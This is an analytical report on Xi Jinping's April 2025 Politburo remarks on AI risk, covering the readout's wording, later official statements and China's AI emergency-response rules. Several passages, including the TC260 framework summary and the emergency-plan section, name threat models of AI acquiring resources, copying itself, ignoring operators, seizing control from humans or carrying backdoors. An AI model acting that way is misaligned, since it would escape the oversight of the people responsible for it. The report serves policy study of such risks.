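# Xi Jinping's April 2025 Politburo remarks on AI risks, oversight and law

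## The April 2025 study session and what Xi said about AI risk

On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, told the Party's Politburo that artificial intelligence brings unprecedented risks and challenges. He called for faster work on laws and other rules for AI, and for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response, to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. The state news agency Xinhua published an official summary, or readout, the next day. The readout covers risk in one two-sentence paragraph, which this report calls the risk passage.

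The Politburo is the group of senior officials, 24 in 2025, that leads the Party between meetings of the much larger Central Committee. Because the Party directs the ministries, the courts and the legislature, the government tends to work on the Politburo's priorities.

### How a study session works

Xi spoke at a collective study session, a regular Politburo meeting on a single subject. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the readout as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). According to the translator's notes, sessions take place roughly every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full Politburo meeting. One or more outside experts lecture, and Xi then speaks on the topic. His predecessor, Hu Jintao, began the practice after taking over the Party in 2002.

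Party staff choose the expert who will lecture at a study session and then work with that person until the lecture fits the leader's priorities, according to an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. A professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 reported more than three months of preparation for a meeting of about two hours, and there can be as many as three rehearsals. The main points are therefore probably settled before the Politburo meets. ChinaTalk's contributor thinks the sessions usually establish and publicize a view that the leader already holds, and rarely introduce a new policy.

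Xi's remarks at such a meeting are directed at the bureaucracy and do not have the force of law, so regulators cannot fine companies for ignoring them. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who said the purposes of the sessions include sending signals to lower officials and "forging consensus."

Institutions circulate the readout through routine study materials. In its study guide for May 2025, Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) put the AI readout third on its list of compulsory reading for staff and students. The Party committee of a provincial drug regulator reprinted it in a packet of study material, Fujian Medical Products Administration's *理论学习参考* (2025), although AI is not the regulator's main work. Later policy documents sometimes quote study sessions too. ChinaTalk gives the example of blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind Bitcoin. Xi spoke about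 it at a study session in 2019, and the industry ministry quoted the session in its 2021 guidance.

The April 2025 meeting was the 20th study session of the current Politburo, which took office in October 2022. It was only the second Politburo study session on AI, after one in October 2018. Earlier sessions had dealt with energy security and public safety, and Huanqiu's *时政新闻眼丨中央政治局今年第二次集体学习,为何聚焦提高这一能力?* covers the 25th, on disaster relief, in April 2026. The choice of AI for a session shows that the subject matters to Xi, but not that it matters more to him than the others.

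ChinaTalk's contributor links the timing of the AI session to DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose models drew worldwide attention in December 2024 and January 2025. If preparation began in January and took a few months, the session would have fallen in April. This is a reasonable guess based on the timing.

The session's official subject was "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI (加强人工智能发展和监管). The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who specialises in pattern recognition and computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Helen Toner of CSET, writing in Webster and Loke's *Forum*, a set of specialist comments published the following week, took the choice of an "old-school" researcher as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in the newest kinds of AI. ChinaTalk's contributor instead pointed to Zheng's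 past remarks that AI is a double-edged sword. The evidence for either reading is limited, because the lecture is unpublished and the readout says only that Zheng explained the subject and "put forward suggestions".

### What the public has to go on

The Chinese text, Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, is the fullest public account of the meeting. It summarizes Xi's remarks in reported speech, with verbs such as "pointed out" and "stressed," and puts none of them in quotation marks. Analysts are therefore closely parsing wording that Xinhua released on Xi's behalf, which may or may not match what he said.

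A fuller text could still appear, because the Party later publishes some of these speeches, usually in Qiushi, a flagship journal of the Central Committee. Qiushi published Xi's speech at the 30 January 2026 study session, on industries of the future, about four months after the session as *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (Xi, 2026). No fuller version of the AI speech seems to have appeared there by early December 2026, more than nineteen months after the April 2025 session. The closest article in subject is one on cyberspace governance, which Xinhua's *Xi's article on cyberspace governance to be published* (2026) announced for the 1 December issue.

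Collections of Xi's works are the other likely place to find a longer text of the AI speech. The second volume of *On Comprehensively Deepening Reform* contains 92 texts from January 2019 to April 2025, the latest from five days after the AI session. Xinhua (2025) described the volume's main pieces, including part of a speech from a January 2024 study session on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth driven by innovation. It did not mention the AI speech, but it left out many of the 92 texts, so an extract could be among those. Still, when Wang and Zhang (2026) surveyed Xi's statements on AI in a July 2026 Xinhua feature, *学习手记丨习近平总书记指引人工智能发展与治理*, they drew on the same sentences as the readout and added nothing longer from the April speech.

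The passage on risk makes up about a tenth of the readout, which has eight paragraphs, six of them reporting Xi's speech. Xi begins with AI's importance, China's progress and its remaining weaknesses in basic theory and core technology (CSET's translation leaves out the sentence on weaknesses). He then covers basic research and chips, the merging of AI with industry, and government support through taxes, procurement and education. The risk passage comes next, and the last paragraph deals with international cooperation and help for poorer countries. Xi also mentions oversight briefly in the opening paragraph of the speech, where he asks for better regulatory institutions.

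A tenth is a good deal for this kind of document. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety group, pointed out in Webster and Loke's collection that high-level Party documents often give the subject only a sentence or two.

### The wording of the risk passage

Three English versions are in common use: CSET's; the side-by-side text in *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, from the Washington think tank CSIS; and the official version, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). The gist is the same in all three, but several phrases differ. The last row of the table comes from the earlier paragraph on chips and software.

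| Chinese | CSET | CSIS | Xinhua, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 前所未遇风险挑战 | unprecedented risks and challenges | unprecedented risks and challenges | risks and challenges not seen before |
| 趋势和规律 | trends and laws | trends and laws | trends and regularity |
| 应用规范 | application specifications | application norms | application norms |
| 技术监测 | technology monitoring | technology monitoring | technical monitoring |
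| 体系 | systems | system | systems |
| 自主可控 | autonomously controllable | autonomous, controllable | autonomous, controllable |

Xi opens by saying that AI brings development opportunities that are 前所未有 ("never existed before") and risks and challenges that are 前所未遇 ("never encountered before"). The phrases differ by one character. CSET and CSIS translate both as "unprecedented", while Xinhua's English version distinguishes them. "Unprecedented" can easily suggest size, whereas the Chinese phrase for the risks is closer to saying that nobody has dealt with such things and there is no past case to copy. The difference may be only stylistic, since formal Chinese often varies a word in parallel sentences. The order is clearer, with opportunities first and risks second.

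Next, Xi tells officials to grasp the "trends and laws" of AI's development. "Laws" here translates 规律, which means regular patterns in how something develops, not legislation. The term is common in Party theory. According to Xinhua's summary, Xi's report to the 2022 Party congress used it for the patterns governing Communist Party rule, the building of socialism and the development of human society. Here, Xi is in effect telling officials to understand where AI is going as well as to regulate it.

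Legislation comes in the following clause. Xi wants officials to speed up (加紧) both the writing of new rules and the improvement of existing ones, and lists four kinds:

- 法律法规, laws and regulations. In China the National People's Congress, the legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws, while the State Council, or cabinet, issues administrative regulations.
- 政策制度, policies and the institutional arrangements for carrying them out.
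- 应用规范, norms for how people and organisations apply AI.
- 伦理准则, ethical guidelines, which often have no penalties behind them.

The demand for speed applies equally to all four. An official who quickly issued ethical guidelines could claim to be following the instruction as well as one who drafted a statute. The passage does not call for a single, comprehensive AI law.

Xi then called for three systems that cover successive stages of an incident: 技术监测 (technical monitoring), 风险预警 (risk early warning) and 应急响应 (emergency response). Wagner and Zhou considered the specific phrase new, although some earlier ethics guidelines and emergency plans had similar mechanisms. The verb 构建 (to build or construct) suggests that Xi thought the systems were not yet complete.

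The Chinese wording of these items is ambiguous in two ways. 技术监测 can mean monitoring the technology, such as what new models can do, or monitoring by technical means, such as software that scans for harmful output. 体系 ("system") appears only once, after all three items, and Chinese does not mark the plural, so Xi may have meant three separate systems or one with three parts. Translators have rendered it both ways.

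The passage ends with the aim of ensuring that AI is safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控), a formula officials had used since at least the 2018 session. The first word, 安全, is hard to translate because it covers both "safe" and "secure". It is the ordinary word for safety from accidents, and also the second half of 国家安全, "national security". An English reader who sees "AI safety" may think of models that produce unintended results, while a Chinese official might as readily think of hackers, leaked data or threats to political stability. Graham Webster, the editor of the specialist collection, notes that DigiChina chose "secure" when it translated the same formula in 2018, and that the right choice varies by context.

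"Controllable" is also easy to misread, because Xi appears to use it in two senses. In the paragraph on chips and software, he calls for a hardware and software base that is 自主可控, which CSET translates as "autonomously controllable". Webster explains 自主 as independence from troublesome foreign suppliers or interference, so the phrase is about whether China controls its supply of technology, not about machines acting on their own. In the risk passage, 可控 stands alone and describes AI itself, most naturally in the sense that people can keep it in check. A model trained on Chinese chips with Chinese software would count as 自主可控 even if nobody could stop it once it was running. An imported system with a reliable off switch would be controllable only in the sense used in the risk passage.

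The passage gives no example of a risk, specifies no type of AI, names no agency responsible for the three systems, and sets no deadline or penalty. Toner observed that the whole readout doesn't mention generative AI, large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. Some of these omissions are typical of readouts, and the paragraphs on industry don't name agencies or dates either. But those paragraphs include specifics such as high-end chips, tax policy and government procurement, while the one on risk gives no comparable detail about the dangers.

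Xi's April speech is unpublished, and it may have been more specific than the summary or just as vague. In the January 2026 speech that Qiushi printed, he used the same wording for the three systems and immediately gave examples of what they are meant to address: technology slipping out of control, breakdowns of ethical norms and abuse of data.

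## Which risks Xi meant, and whether his position had changed

Xi's April 2025 remarks on AI risks had the same aim as his earlier ones but placed more emphasis on the risks. He described them in stronger terms and at greater length than before, and asked for specific systems to deal with them. He came closest to naming a particular risk in July 2026, when he called for measures against "loss of control". The phrase usually means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, though Chinese officials also use it for other things.

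### The official wording from 2018 to 2026

| | Oct 2018 | July 2024 | Feb 2025 | April 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion | study session on AI | Central Committee decision | study session on public safety | study session on AI | World AI Conference |
| AI should be controllable | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Laws or other rules for AI safety | yes | "oversight systems" | no | yes | yes |
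| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| "Unprecedented" risks | no | no | no | yes | no |
| "Loss of control" of AI | no | no | no | no | yes |

In 2018 Xi asked officials to analyse and prevent the "potential risks" of AI. In DigiChina's translation the request is one sentence near the end of a long paragraph about using AI in schools, hospitals, housing and policing. He also wanted laws, institutions and ethical principles for AI, and told officials to grasp its "natural laws of development". The call for legislation and the advice about "trends and laws" in the 2025 readout therefore date back six and a half years.

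The next important text was the decision of the Third Plenum, a July 2024 meeting of the full Central Committee that set out the Party's reform plans. In it, the Committee promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The promise takes up half a sentence at the end of an item on public security that also covers disasters, workplace accidents, food, drugs and biosafety. Generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, appears in a different item, on managing the internet and public opinion. The Party was thus already treating AI as both a possible cause of accidents and a matter of information control. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) took the decision as proof that AI safety had "moved rapidly up the Party's agenda", which would place the shift nine months before the Politburo session.

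Xi returned to the subject on 28 February 2025, at a study session on making China safer. According to CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Unwavering Implementation of the Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025), he wanted officials to prevent accidents instead of reacting to them, and he listed AI last among the fields that needed work, after disaster relief, industrial safety, food and drugs, and cybersecurity. He had just told them, in a sentence that did not mention AI, to put political security first, meaning the security of the political system, its institutions and its ideology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) links the session to the revised National Emergency Response Plan, which had mentioned AI three days earlier, and describes AI safety as moving steadily into security planning.

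Eight weeks later the Politburo held a study session devoted to AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025), this was the first time the Chinese government had called AI's risks unprecedented, and the three systems were among the most specific safety mechanisms in any high-level document so far. The systems were new for AI, but the Central Committee's 2024 decision had already asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for disease, and for monitoring and early warning in biosafety. Xi was applying to AI a procedure that officials knew from epidemics. This suggests that he, or whoever drafted the speech, thought AI could cause emergencies as well as ongoing minor complaints.

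Then came the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Xi gave the keynote, and Xinhua published it in full as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), so for once outsiders could read the whole speech. Risk was the second of his four main points. He repeated the request for laws and the three systems, and added three things:

- AI may trigger "inherent and secondary risks", which countries should take seriously.
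- Countries should prevent "abuses and malicious use".
- AI should be "always under human control".

Near the end he also asked for constant work on measures "to forestall loss of control". In the official English text, "unprecedented" describes the pace of innovation, and he did not repeat that the risks were unprecedented.

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, had already argued at the same conference a year earlier that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's forum on the 2026 speech, called its reference to "loss of control" Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, since his January remark about it came in a speech on future industries in general.

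Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, in the same forum, saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She argues that Chinese leaders could treat the safety of the most advanced models as a distant problem while Chinese companies lagged, but can't now that those companies are close to the frontier. The timing fits, since DeepSeek's success came just before the April 2025 session. But a country with competitive models also has more reason to look responsible to foreign customers, and Xi was speaking to foreign heads of state. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

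### What specialists made of the April remarks

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called the April speech Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date" in Webster and Loke's collection. The earlier texts support this, since none is as strong or as long on the subject. Singer also suggested that the leadership recognized "substantial risks from powerful AI models". The risk passage doesn't clearly support that, because its wording would apply equally well to face-recognition cameras or a bank's lending software.

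Helen Toner was struck by how little had changed since 2018, and she is clearly right about Xi's aims. Her other point, about his silence on language models and artificial general intelligence (AGI), now looks weaker than it did in 2025. In the July 2026 speech, Xi asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and warned about loss of control, but he still did not mention language models, agents or AGI. He seems to avoid these technical terms even when discussing the kind of danger that people in Silicon Valley associate with them.

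Official summaries can also omit important lines. On the day of the Shanghai speech, the foreign ministry published a long summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). It includes the line about human control but omits the one about loss of control, which Arcesati found most notable. Xinhua may have trimmed the April 2025 speech in the same way, so the lack of examples in the readout is poor evidence that Xi gave none.

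Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI thought the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. They noted that the rules in force dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias, while standards bodies and national security experts were increasingly writing about more extreme dangers, including threats to human existence. They therefore thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had covered the risks of the most advanced systems. Of the readings published at the time, theirs relies on the fewest assumptions beyond the text and has held up best.

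ChinaTalk's contributor made the strongest claim, that the ideas of safety-minded scientists were "finding resonance at the very top of the Party hierarchy". The contributor had in mind Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award (the field's highest prize), and Xue Lan, a public policy professor at Tsinghua University who has lectured at three Politburo study sessions. Both are involved in the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. In February 2025, two months before Xi called for early warning, the association circulated documents in Paris that proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause catastrophe. The contributor also noted that Xi had highly praised Yao in a letter to him, and that Gao Wen, who lectured at the 2018 session, later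 co-wrote a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence.

This shows that the scientists had access, but their influence is harder to establish. The association wanted warning of catastrophic or existential risks, and neither adjective appears in the readout. "Early warning" is also ordinary language in Chinese emergency management, as the 2024 decision shows. Xue could still have passed on the association's idea, because his most recent Politburo lecture, in 2019, was on emergency management, but officials would have known the phrase without him.

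Singer's second piece of evidence for influence was that Xi called AI a potential public good for humanity. An international group of scientists that includes Yao and Xue had used the phrase "global public good" in a 2024 statement. ChinaTalk's contributor noticed that the scientists applied the term to AI *safety*, while Xi applied it to AI itself. If Xi's drafters did borrow the phrase, they also changed "global" to "international".

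Singer was more cautious in a longer study that summer with Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). They wrote that Xi's speech suggests the association's members "may be influencing" the leadership. They thought the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions, and they found few signs that the association would test models or do other safety work at home.

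### Evidence for loss of control and weapons

Concordia AI reported that Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo in April, devoted one slide to safety and governance when he spoke at the World AI Conference three months later. He argued that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that rushing AI into use might give a company or country a temporary lead, but would probably make the systems harder to explain and supervise.

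That is a clear warning about loss of control from the only outside expert known to have briefed the Politburo on AI that spring. He may have said something similar in April, but Concordia AI had not known him to speak publicly about such risks before July, and he may have formed or sharpened the view after the session. His later talk makes it more likely that the Politburo heard about loss of control, but it is not evidence of what Xi took from the lecture.

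Better evidence of what officials had in mind is a list of risks published seven months before the session by TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The list, in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), includes familiar problems such as bias, invented facts and leaked data, along with three much larger ones. AI-generated content could threaten "ideological security". AI could help people without expertise make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. And a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans". This last risk comes at the end of the list, under ethical risks, but the committee does not say that the order is a ranking.

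TC260 and China's computer emergency centre issued a second version in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that it contained much more about catastrophic risks than the first. The drafters worried that terrorists could obtain weapons knowledge through AI, and they proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They also wanted humans to make the final decision at critical stages. China Daily reported two of the document's warnings, one that self-aware AI could not be ruled out and one about falling demand for labour.

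Neither version is binding, and nobody outside the leadership knows whether Xi has read them. People from government-linked institutes, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei drafted them. But the first version put weapons misuse and loss of control on an official list before Xi spoke, so an official who heard "unprecedented risks" in April 2025 could have thought of both without reading a foreign newsletter.

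The framework also helps interpret Xi's odd phrase from 2026, "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Arcesati took "inherent" as a possible sign that Xi worries about flaws in how developers design models. But in the 2024 framework, "inherent" is a heading that covers bias, poisoned training data, stolen code and even foreign restrictions on the supply of chips. The word behind "secondary" can also mean "derivative", and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) uses "derivative risks" for AI's indirect effects, including lost jobs, heavy electricity use, students who stop thinking for themselves and, at the extreme, self-aware AI beyond human control. If Xi was using the standards writers' categories, his phrase and "abuses and malicious use" together would cover nearly their whole list, so the phrase would not single out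 any one danger.

"Loss of control" has a similar problem. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS), found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It offers two senses: a thing stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. TC260 uses the term just as loosely. The official English text of its 2024 framework uses "loss of control" for what can happen to a self-driving car or a medical system after misuse or an outside attack. The 2025 version also uses it for weapons knowledge getting into the wrong hands.

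MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute, presents the Shanghai speech as a warning that AI "could escape human control". Xi may well have meant this, since he had said earlier in the speech that AI must always stay under human control. But he could have used the same words about faulty robots, so the memo's reading needs some care.

### Evidence for political and state security

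On 15 April 2025, ten days before the study session, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published a long essay on national security in Qiushi. Chen's ministry is China's civilian intelligence service, and its work includes protecting the Party's hold on power. AI was the only technology he named in his paragraph on technological change. He wrote that advanced countries were maliciously trying to stop others from catching up, and that AI could reshape civilization, the global balance of power and the way states govern society. He too wanted technology to be "safe, reliable and controllable". Concordia AI, which summarized the essay, took this slogan as a hint that Chen was concerned about loss of control. That seems a stretch, because officials had been repeating the slogan for years and the worries Chen spelled out were about who holds power and whether AI will shift it.

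Others close to the security services and the leadership were also thinking about rivalry. In a December 2024 essay described by Concordia AI, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the security authorities, listed developing more slowly than other countries among the risks of AI. The essay also covered deepfakes, cyberattacks and the use of AI for weapons of mass destruction. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's top seven leaders, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked competition over AI was a "gray rhino", a highly probable but neglected danger. "Risks and challenges" in the April readout could easily include falling behind the United States or being dragged into a reckless race with it.

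A later study session counts against the simple version of the political reading, in which Xi fears AI because chatbots might spread ideas the Party forbids. On 28 November 2025 the Politburo met to discuss control of the internet, and Xi wanted a stronger long-term system for keeping online life "clean and correct". CSET, introducing its translation of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025), concluded that the Party was still worried about controlling online discussion but that Xi appeared to see AI more as a help than a threat. He had hinted at this in 2018, when he asked for more AI in policing and social governance in the same paragraph as his warning about potential risks. He could still find AI useful and worry about how other people use it.

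Enforcement is stronger evidence. As of October 2025, Sheehan and Singer judged that controlling politically sensitive content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Weapons misuse and loss of control appeared in non-binding guidance.

### Why both readings can be true

Chinese officials can worry about all of these dangers at once, and mostly they have. TC260 put ideological security and AI takeover on one list. Sheehan and Singer connect the two in passing when they write of AI that could escape human "and therefore the party's" control. If nobody can switch off a system, neither can the Party, which demands control over every important institution and so has its own reasons to dislike such a system, whatever it thinks about the fate of humanity.

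Vagueness is also useful in a speech to the whole bureaucracy, because different agencies can read "unprecedented risks" differently and all still follow the instruction. The internet regulator can apply the phrase to content, the standards committee to weapons knowledge, and the Ministry of State Security to foreign rivals.

The readings imply different priorities when officials must decide what to check first. One chatbot might refuse every politically sensitive question but explain how to grow a dangerous virus, while another might refuse to help with the virus but talk freely about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The risk passage gives no guidance on which is worse. Xi's February 2025 remarks do set a general order of priority, with political security first and AI further down, beside food and drug safety.

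## Technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response

Xi's terms for the three systems are standard in Chinese disaster management, and officials had begun applying them to AI before he spoke. By late 2026, China required all network operators, including AI companies, to report serious cybersecurity incidents, and it had a voluntary emergency guide for chatbots and similar services. It had much less in place for detecting dangerous models before anyone used them. In September 2026, the minister of state security was still calling for a platform to monitor AI risks and warn of them early.

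### Where the three systems come from

Chinese officials handle floods, factory explosions and epidemics under the Emergency Response Law, which dates from 2007. It covers sudden events that cause or could cause serious harm to society and require emergency measures. *Emergency Response Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2024) compares the drafts of the latest revision with the final text, which legislators adopted in June 2024 and which took effect that November. The law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and rebuilding. Xi's "technical monitoring" and "risk early warning" match the second phase, and his "emergency response" matches the third.

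For a flood, monitoring means reading river gauges, early warning means telling people downstream before the water arrives, and response means evacuating them. The AI equivalents are less settled. Xi's phrase is broad enough to cover both a provider scanning conversations for a user who keeps asking how to grow a virus and a laboratory testing whether a new model can give useful answers to such questions.

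Early warning requires deciding in advance which results are alarming and who must be told. Emergency response could mean taking a chatbot offline, going back to an earlier version, or cutting off the computers a runaway system depends on. Taking a service offline helps little once a developer has published the underlying model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does, because the copies run on machines the developer doesn't control.

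### AI in the National Emergency Response Plan

The Central Committee and the State Council issued the National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025, two months before the study session, replacing a 2005 plan. It covers how the central leadership handles the most serious emergencies and guides officials at every lower level.

AI appears in it once, in an instruction to local governments and ministries to improve their monitoring networks. "AI security" (人工智能安全) is the last of 22 things they should monitor, directly after financial anomalies and network data security. The list begins with the weather and also includes earthquakes, objects in space, traffic, infectious diseases and plant pests.

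The plan doesn't mention AI in the two passages that matter more for deciding who acts. One defines the types of emergency and gives many examples, including cybersecurity, data and information security incidents, which count as accidents. The other divides the work among ministries. For example, health emergencies go to the National Health Commission, and cybersecurity, data and information incidents go to the Party's cyberspace office, which is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) under its Party name. A chatbot company that leaked its users' records would therefore know to contact the CAC. The CAC would probably also take the case if an AI system ignored its operators and copied itself onto other computers, but the plan doesn't settle that.

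*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the academic conference FAccT, says the plan lists AI with earthquakes, network data security and infectious diseases among areas requiring "mass monitoring and prevention". It infers from this that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, and defines a catastrophe as an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

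The plan's text supports a weaker conclusion, that whoever added AI to the list evidently thought it could cause an emergency, though not necessarily a catastrophe. The lowest of the four official grades of emergency is "general". Earthquakes are nineteen places further up the list, while the items closer to AI include food and drug safety and plant pests, which cause many problems that fall well short of catastrophe. The phrase about mass monitoring belongs to a separate clause, on combining the work of specialists with reports from ordinary people.

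The plan gives some support to Zhang and colleagues' reading. Its opening section calls for "extreme-case thinking", and a later one directs officials to raise the level of response decisively for improbable, high-risk events outside normal experience. But those instructions apply to every hazard, and the drafters would presumably have written them without AI. The better evidence is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which includes weapons and loss of control in its list of risks. Zhang and colleagues also cite the framework, so their conclusion is sounder than their argument from the plan.

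Under the plan, public warnings come in four colours, from blue up to red, and the State Council or the departments it chooses must set the criteria for each. Setting these criteria for AI would take a lot of work, because someone would first have to decide what to measure. Meteorologists, by contrast, have long experience of deciding when rain warrants an orange warning.

### The emergency guide for generative AI

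TC260 went furthest in turning the general model into instructions for AI companies. It published a draft guide on 18 December 2024 and took comments for thirteen days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security* (2024). It adopted the final version on 15 September 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025) describes advice for companies that provide generative AI services and for the government departments that deal with incidents. The guide only recommends practices, so ignoring it doesn't in itself break the law.

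Its phases follow the Emergency Response Law closely, with slightly different names, which appear in LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025).

| Phase in the law | Phase in the guide | What a provider should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Emergency preparation | Write plans for each type and level of incident; form and train a response team; hold drills; keep keyword libraries and a database of known risks |
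| Monitoring and early warning | Monitoring and early warning | Monitor what goes into and comes out of the model; analyse the data; set automatic alerts |
| Response and rescue | Emergency handling | Grade the incident; activate the plan; investigate; fix, restore and test the service |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Review and improvement | Evaluate the response; run simulations; record the lessons |

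The guide sorts incidents into ten categories. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks as examples. TC260 took the categories from a 2023 national standard on cybersecurity incidents and applied them to AI. Zhang and colleagues report that the guide also covers model tampering, backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and AI-generated cyberattacks.

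Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) describes the guide more narrowly in its headline, as a content control standard, although the consultancy acknowledges that the guide covers a range of risks. The keyword libraries support the headline, since companies use such lists mainly to catch forbidden or harmful text, and the lists would be little use against a stolen model.

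Incidents have four levels of severity, which the draft called particularly severe, severe, moderate and general. The level depends on the importance of the affected service and data, the business losses and the harm to society. Providers should report incidents at Levels 1 to 3 immediately and those at Level 4, the mildest, routinely.

Suppose a company runs a health chatbot with several million users, and an update makes it recommend three times the safe dose of a children's fever medicine.

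1. In the preparation phase, before the update, the company has written a plan for false medical advice, put a doctor and two engineers on the response team, and practised switching off the chatbot's medical answers.
2. In the monitoring phase, software compares the doses in the chatbot's answers with a reference list and sends an alert that evening. Forty parents have already read the advice, and three children are in hospital.
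3. In the handling phase, the team grades the incident and reports it at once. It then switches off medical answers, warns the parents, finds the fault, restores the earlier version and tests it before reopening the service.
4. In the review phase, the company discovers that nobody had checked doses before releasing the update. It adds the check and rehearses the whole episode a month later.

Level 3 seems the most likely grade. Level 4 would be too low because children have been harmed, but the harm is limited to a few families, no hospital depends on the chatbot and the company has lost little money. If hospitals in several provinces had used the chatbot to prescribe medicine and hundreds of children had fallen ill, the team would have to consider Level 2 or Level 1. According to Werner (2024), in *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI*, TC260's draft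 included a similar example of misleading medical information that required quick correction.

Chinese law also contains a stronger reporting duty, but it may not cover this incident. On 11 September 2025 the CAC issued rules, effective 1 November, that require all network operators in China, including foreign ones, to report cybersecurity incidents above a certain size. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives the example of an incident affecting the personal information of more than a million citizens. The rules add detail to operators' existing duty under the Cybersecurity Law to activate their emergency plans, take remedial action and report, according to CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents*.

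The company would clearly have to report the theft of two million chatbot users' records. It is much less clear that a wrong dose counts as a cybersecurity incident when nobody has broken in and no data has leaked. The required contents of a report also suggest that it may not. According to Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China*, they include the affected systems, the likely cause, leads for tracing the source and, after a ransomware attack, the sum demanded, but not the model's capabilities.

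### Warning of dangerous abilities before release

Zhang and colleagues see preparation for catastrophe as the main gap, writing that it "remain[s] underdeveloped". They credit regulators with a foundation of pre-release assessments, continuous monitoring and rapid response, but find that these measures mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They compare what they want to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

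Their remedy is the frontier safety policy, in which a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if its models reach particular levels of ability. One threshold might be the ability to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The developer would test its models at set intervals, including by comparing how well people do with the model and with only other tools. If a model crossed the threshold, the developer would have to apply the promised safeguards, such as stronger filters or tighter protection against theft, and hold back the release if they didn't work. The American AI company Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025.

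The paper fits this into the Chinese model by treating the promises as preparedness and the tests as monitoring and early warning. It compares the tests to the work of the China Earthquake Administration. The comparison is a little strained, because a seismograph detects an earthquake that has begun, while a test shows only that a model could do harm if somebody misused it or it went wrong. The Emergency Response Law is about sudden events, and a bad test result may not be one, so the obligation to test would need some other legal basis.

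The paper proposes building on China's existing registration process for generative AI. Providers of public generative AI services that could influence or mobilise public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment. A national standard lists 31 risks for them to check, from banned content to discrimination and unreliable answers. The proposal would add tests for catastrophic risks and make a frontier safety policy part of the required paperwork. TC260 set a partial precedent in a February 2024 draft of its safety requirements, which asked developers to pay attention to AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons.

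This would be a fairly small change for officials, which is its main attraction. But companies register a model when they want to offer it to the public. A company that used a powerful model only for its own research might never register it, and Zheng Nanning's warning about AI that runs its own training applies most directly to such research.

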